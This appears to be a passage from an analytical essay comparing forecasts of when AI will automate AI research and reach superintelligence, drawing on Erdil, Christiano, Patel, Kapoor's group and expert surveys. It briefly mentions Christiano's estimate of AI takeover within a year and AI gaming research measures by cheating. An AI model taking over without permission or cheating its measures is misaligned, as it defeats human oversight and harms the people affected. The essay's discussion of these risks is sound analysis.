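Suppose an explosion would lead to full automation almost at once, and Erdil raised his probability of an explosion before 2029 from 20% to 51%. His median would move from 2040 to 2028, even if he changed nothing else. A median is only the date at which the probability passes 50%, so it can move a long way when a forecast has some chance of very early arrival and a long tail of later dates.

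Erdil's two figures also imply rough yearly chances. A 20% chance before 2029 works out at about 10% a year, while reaching 50% by the middle of 2040 requires an average of only about 4% a year after that. This pattern makes sense for someone who thinks the present rapid progress will either set off an explosion soon or give way to a longer period of ordinary research.

Erdil's and Kokotajlo's dates have both moved earlier, but the ratio between their expected waits has stayed large. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, Erdil recalls a November 2023 discussion with Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra. Cotra's expected wait was about three times Kokotajlo's, and Erdil's was about three times Cotra's, or about nine times Kokotajlo's. In an April 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil expected AI to be able to do all remote work around 2045. He now expects full automation, which is at least as demanding,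 in 2040. That is still about 13 years away, while Kokotajlo's date for superintelligence is roughly one year away.

Erdil's reasons seem to have shifted as well. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, whose poster had not listened to the recording, he used to expect AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to drive substantial economic growth, while his colleague Matthew Barnett expected 10 to 15. They disagreed mainly about whether acting independently in the world is a much harder problem for AI than specialised intelligence, a question about distance. Erdil now attributes most of his disagreement with Kokotajlo to the feedback.

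He also made predictions for 2027 that will soon show whether he is still underestimating progress. He expects that by then AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam (a large online games shop) and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. If both happen on time, they will support his view of ordinary progress but provide little evidence about an explosion.

### Christiano's one-in-three chance

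Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave an even more urgent forecast in an interview on 16 November (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Speaking as a private citizen, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. By superintelligence he meant AI that is much better than people at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling.

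His main reason, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, is that companies are increasingly automating AI development. Automation gives them more and better research labour, and he expects both the amount and the quality to grow quickly. In terms of the arrival formula, he is claiming that the speedup will rise steeply over the next few months.

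Christiano made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff, and his forecast is compatible with it, though it may look like a reversal. That case always included early help from AI, and he now thinks this help has become large enough to matter within months. Progress could have been gradual until now and still become very fast.

Christiano's forecast of a one-in-three chance within a year is close to Kokotajlo's of 50% or more by the end of 2028, which covers more than twice as much time. If Christiano's yearly chance stayed the same until then, it would add up to about 58%. He might expect it to change, because a year without superintelligence would be some evidence that the feedback was weaker than he had thought. The comparable yearly figure for Erdil is about 10%, less than a third of Christiano's.

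Mowshowitz falls between them on a less demanding milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which he thinks has slightly less than an even chance of arriving in 2027. He would be surprised but not shocked if nobody slowed down and nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028. He also points out that small changes in how fast an exponential process accelerates can move its dates a lot, so even people who share a model shouldn't expect to agree on the year.

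### Patel's change of mind

Patel changed his forecast more than any of his guests did. Early in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best humans at AI research within a couple of years, and possibly a couple of months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and considers 2027 plausible.

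Part of his evidence is how heavily researchers already use AI. OpenAI reported in September that the top tenth of users among its researchers had gone from using about $1,000 of internal coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 a day by the end of August. This shows that they found the agents worth using much more, but not that their research went seven times as fast, because spending doesn't measure research output.

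Patel found AI's rapid progress in mathematics more persuasive. Toby Ord has objected that AI is automating proof, and that there is very little evidence so far that it can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel responds that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, so it may not need them to transform AI research either.

He thinks AI research may suit these systems even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, and a long list of proved conjectures is useful to them mainly for the ideas it leads to. AI companies mostly want to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or models smarter, so they would benefit more than mathematicians from trying thousands of combinations of existing ideas, even if this produced no deep theory.

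The transformer is one of his examples. Before it appeared in 2017, several researchers had seen that attention, its central mechanism, made training easier to run in parallel and helped carry information across long passages of text. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and friend of Patel's, argues that someone could have invented the transformer two years sooner. A tireless AI that knew the whole literature might have combined these findings.

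If Douglas is right, this is good evidence that AI could find neglected combinations of ideas. But finding them would be more like a one-time jump than a lasting speedup. If the field has missed two years' worth of progress that was already within reach, finding it all at once would bring human-level AI forward by at most two years, assuming research otherwise continues at its unaided pace. For progress to keep accelerating, AI would also have to find the ideas that come next, and each of those may be harder to find than the last.

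### Everyday users who don't see it

Eleven days later, Patel (2026) answered some of his critics in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. A reader named Jim, who uses AI at work every day, said he wasn't seeing anything like the progress Patel described.

Patel largely accepted this. He said AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that well-defined coding tasks make up only a small fraction of the economy. GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't work as his video editor. His forecast depends on AI becoming very good at AI research first. Those gains would then improve AI in general, with as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

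GPT-3 came out in 2020 and GPT-6 in 2026, so Patel is predicting progress at about six times the average pace of those years. Erdil's example of ten years of progress in six months is a twentyfold speedup. Someone could therefore agree with Erdil that a twentyfold speedup is unlikely and still accept Patel's prediction.

Under Redwood Research's formulas, with no extra computing power for experiments, overall progress at six times the unaided pace requires about a 50-fold increase in research labour, while a 20-fold speedup requires nearly a 500-fold increase. Redwood trusts its formulas only up to a roughly 30-fold increase. Both figures exceed that, but 50 is much closer to what the public evidence covers. A year of progress at six times the unaided pace would also be enough to reach superintelligence only if no more than about six years' worth of unaided progress remained once AI had automated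 the research. Patel's date therefore depends on how much progress remains at that point as much as on the speedup.

Jim's experience is weak evidence against this forecast, because AI could greatly help an AI company with its research while most workers noticed little change. It is stronger evidence about how much progress is still needed to reach human-level AI. If GPT-6 really is worse than people at most things after six years of rapid progress, another six years' worth of progress may not be enough for AI to match people at all of them.

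### Choosing what to measure

Another critic, Cindy Wu, questioned whether AI can just keep raising its score on a measure of progress in AI research. Someone first has to define the measure so that AI can't satisfy it by cheating. They also need data and practice environments that turn a vague goal into something a computer can score. In her view, this is most of the work of building AGI.

Patel replied that good measures already exist. Developers can check how well a language model predicts text it has never seen. They could also measure how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, count the open mathematical problems it solves, or see how soon a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He added that improvements in learning methods tend to carry over to other tasks. Researchers developed the transformer for translation, then found that it was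 also good at generating text and images. They tested early reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and the same methods now help in many other fields.

This is a reasonable answer for the parts of AI research that make learning more efficient. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, also compared model designs and collections of training text from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs. In the public collections, most of the gains from data came from better filtering and synthetic data, which AI researchers can work on without expertise in other subjects. If so, AI researchers could probably automate this work too.

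But the study covered the first stage of training, in which models learn from large amounts of text. Wu's objection also covered the environments in which models practise tasks, where someone has to decide what counts as good legal work or a well-run project. Even if the methods transfer between fields, those standards may not. In ronbodkin's model, slow progress at this kind of judgement was enough to move the date later.

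The best evidence on Wu's side comes from *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a large and growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In the first results of their CRUX evaluations, agents built on leading models attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected their papers.

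Kapoor's group and Patel can both be right about the facts. An AI company doesn't need publishable papers if its agents keep making training cheaper, so rejected papers are compatible with a large speedup in research. The rejections are stronger evidence against the claim that AI is about to take over the whole research process, including choosing the questions. Kapoor and his colleagues plan to repeat the tests with newer models. If the next agents' papers pass review, much of the disagreement about open-ended research should disappear. If reviewers keep rejecting them while METR continues to measure faster progress, it will be harder to infer human-level AI from that progress.

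### When the capability exists and when the world changes

Kapoor and colleagues also disagree with many forecasters about what follows a breakthrough. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they think how fast people and organisations change will limit AI's effects on society more than AI's capabilities will.

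Medicine is their main example. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of safety risks and regulation. Suppose that finding a drug takes four years and testing it takes eight. If AI makes the first stage ten times as fast, patients get the drug after 8.4 years instead of 12. Kapoor and his colleagues want researchers to ask how much testing could safely be done by computer and how regulators could change their procedures. Their position therefore doesn't give a single figure for the delay between an AI capability and its effect, because institutions can lengthen or shorten that delay.

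This argument contradicts a forecast that AI will transform hospitals, courts and schools in 2027, but not a forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher that year, since a company could build one while those institutions carried on much as before. Kapoor's group use the term "technological determinism" for the view that superintelligence would overcome such obstacles. They attribute this view to many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics.

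The weight the obstacles deserve depends partly on how capable the AI is and who controls it. Slow organisations limit how fast people adopt a useful tool, but they would do less to restrain a system acting without anyone's permission, which is the danger that concerns Christiano. He put the risk of AI taking over within the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. If he is right, the world could change sharply before most organisations had finished adopting AI.

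AI revenue depends on both what the systems can do and how widely they are adopted. In his interview with Christiano, Patel asked why revenue growth was slowing if METR had found that progress had doubled. Slow adoption could explain it, as Kapoor's group would expect. So could benchmark gains that customers don't find very useful. A forecaster who uses revenue to date human-level AI has to decide between these explanations, because only the second should make the forecast date later.

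Forecasters' dates also differ partly because some allow for a deliberate slowdown and others don't. Christiano and the AI Futures Project both want a slowdown, but the dates they give assume there won't be one. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Someone who thinks governments will listen to these researchers could accept every technical step in Christiano's forecast and still expect a later date.

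### What the surveys measured

The wording of a question can greatly change the forecast. In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Those asked when AI could do every task gave a date of 2047, while those asked about every occupation gave 2116. Both forecasts assumed that nothing would disrupt scientific progress.

The gap between the dates is hard to justify. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too. Both questions told respondents to think about what was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. Perhaps the word "occupation" still made people think of employers and customers, or of a job's hardest and least defined parts. Neither date precisely measures how difficult AI researchers thought automation would be.

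Respondents also saw some chance of success before the median dates: 10% by 2027 among those who considered tasks, and 10% by 2037 among those who considered occupations. A similar survey a year earlier had put the 50% date for tasks at 2060, 13 years later than this one.

AI Impacts also asked researchers to judge an argument for an intelligence explosion, which holds that once AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. A majority thought the argument had at least about an even chance of being right, but the researchers as a group did not expect this feedback soon.

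A newer survey with a clearer definition of AGI gives a similar median date. Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* results from the eighth round of LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute defined AGI as AI that surpasses experts in the top tenth of their field at 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The panel's median date was 2050.

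The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, before OpenAI's proof about fluid flow in September and METR's findings in November. Some members would probably give earlier dates now. But faster progress alone is unlikely to bring the panel's dates in line with Kokotajlo's. If progress turned out to be twice as fast as the panel had expected, the median wait would shrink from 24 years to 12, which would move the median date to 2038. To expect AGI in 2027, the panel would also have to believe that AGI was much closer than they had thought, or that progress would accelerate much more.

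Some evidence suggests that such panels may be too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, as did Todd in a March 2025 forecast. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that what they predicted would happen in six months usually took between six and 18.

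This record deserves weight in forecasts of the next year or two. It is weaker evidence about 2050, because people can underestimate how quickly benchmark scores will rise and still be right that the last human abilities are far away. The company leaders' errors also matter more when the exact year is important. If a predicted one-year wait can take three years, a forecast of 2027 could become 2029.

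A clear definition at least lets people check a forecast later. As Lee points out, the *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Benaich grades his predictions every year, and counted two of last year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. He could have trouble grading the AGI prediction without a definition.

### Company researchers and academics

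Interviews can show why people disagree, which a median can't. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

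Nearly all the researchers thought AI could eventually improve itself, and only two clearly dismissed the idea. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming and then does more of the research by itself. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their predictions differed beyond these areas of agreement.

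Most researchers at leading companies saw a fairly clear path to automated research through steady improvements. Academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles. Eleven interviewees named computing power as a possible limit and five named data, the two resources that Erdil holds fixed. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of these fifteen thought the hard part was judging ideas, since AI can already generate plenty of them. Patel and Wu's dispute is also largely about judging ideas.

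Researchers inside and outside AI companies work with different evidence. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections to AI progress proved wrong one after another, sometimes by models the public had not yet seen. Of the 20 interviewees with a clear view, half expected companies to keep models that could accelerate AI research internal, and only a fifth expected companies to release them. If most companies keep these models internal, outsiders will know less when the speedup matters most. METR's assessment gives outsiders only some of the missing information, because Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence.

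Each group also has reasons to favor one view. Researchers who believe in rapid progress are more likely to leave academia for an AI company, and the companies benefit when investors expect a lot from AI. In academia, criticism earns respect, and one interviewee said that people who talk about an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". These pressures make agreement within either group weaker evidence, though they don't show which side is right.

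The interviews are more useful for explaining the disagreement than for estimating how many researchers now hold each view. Field and his colleagues found many participants by searching for work on recursive self-improvement, so the sample probably overrepresents researchers who take the idea seriously. The interviews also took place before most of the acceleration that METR measured.

### The forecasts step by step

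The table compares the positions on each part of the forecast. Some forecasters describe the remaining distance or the speedup in words, while survey respondents gave only a date, which combines the two.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Distance | Speedup | View of the feedback | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo | SAR, then Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Short enough to cover much of it in 2027 | About 1.7 from AI in November 2026 | Probably strong once AI research is fully automated | SAR probably in 2027, with a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, if nobody slows down |
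| Christiano | Superintelligence | Possibly less than a year away on the current path | Rising as AI supplies more and better research labour | Could be rapid | One-in-three chance by November 2027, if nobody slows down |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | About six years of recent progress once AI research is automated | About 6 after automation | Strong, because AI companies can measure much of their research | By 2030, and plausibly 2027 |
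| Erdil | Full automation | More than a decade unless the feedback runs away | About 20 in an explosion of the kind he doubts | About a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029 | Median of 2040 |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Transformation of society | Depends on institutions as well as on open-ended abilities | Fast on checkable tasks, with a growing gap on open-ended ones | Possible, but needs direct tests | Set mainly by the pace of human and organisational change |
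| LEAP panel, spring 2026 | AI better than top experts at 90% of non-physical tasks | Combined with speed in a wait of 24 years | Included in the date | Included in the date | Median of 2050 |
| AI Impacts respondents, 2023 | Every task, or every occupation | Combined with speed in a wait of 24 or 93 years | Included in the date | Most gave at least even odds to a tenfold acceleration | 2047 for tasks, 2116 for occupations |
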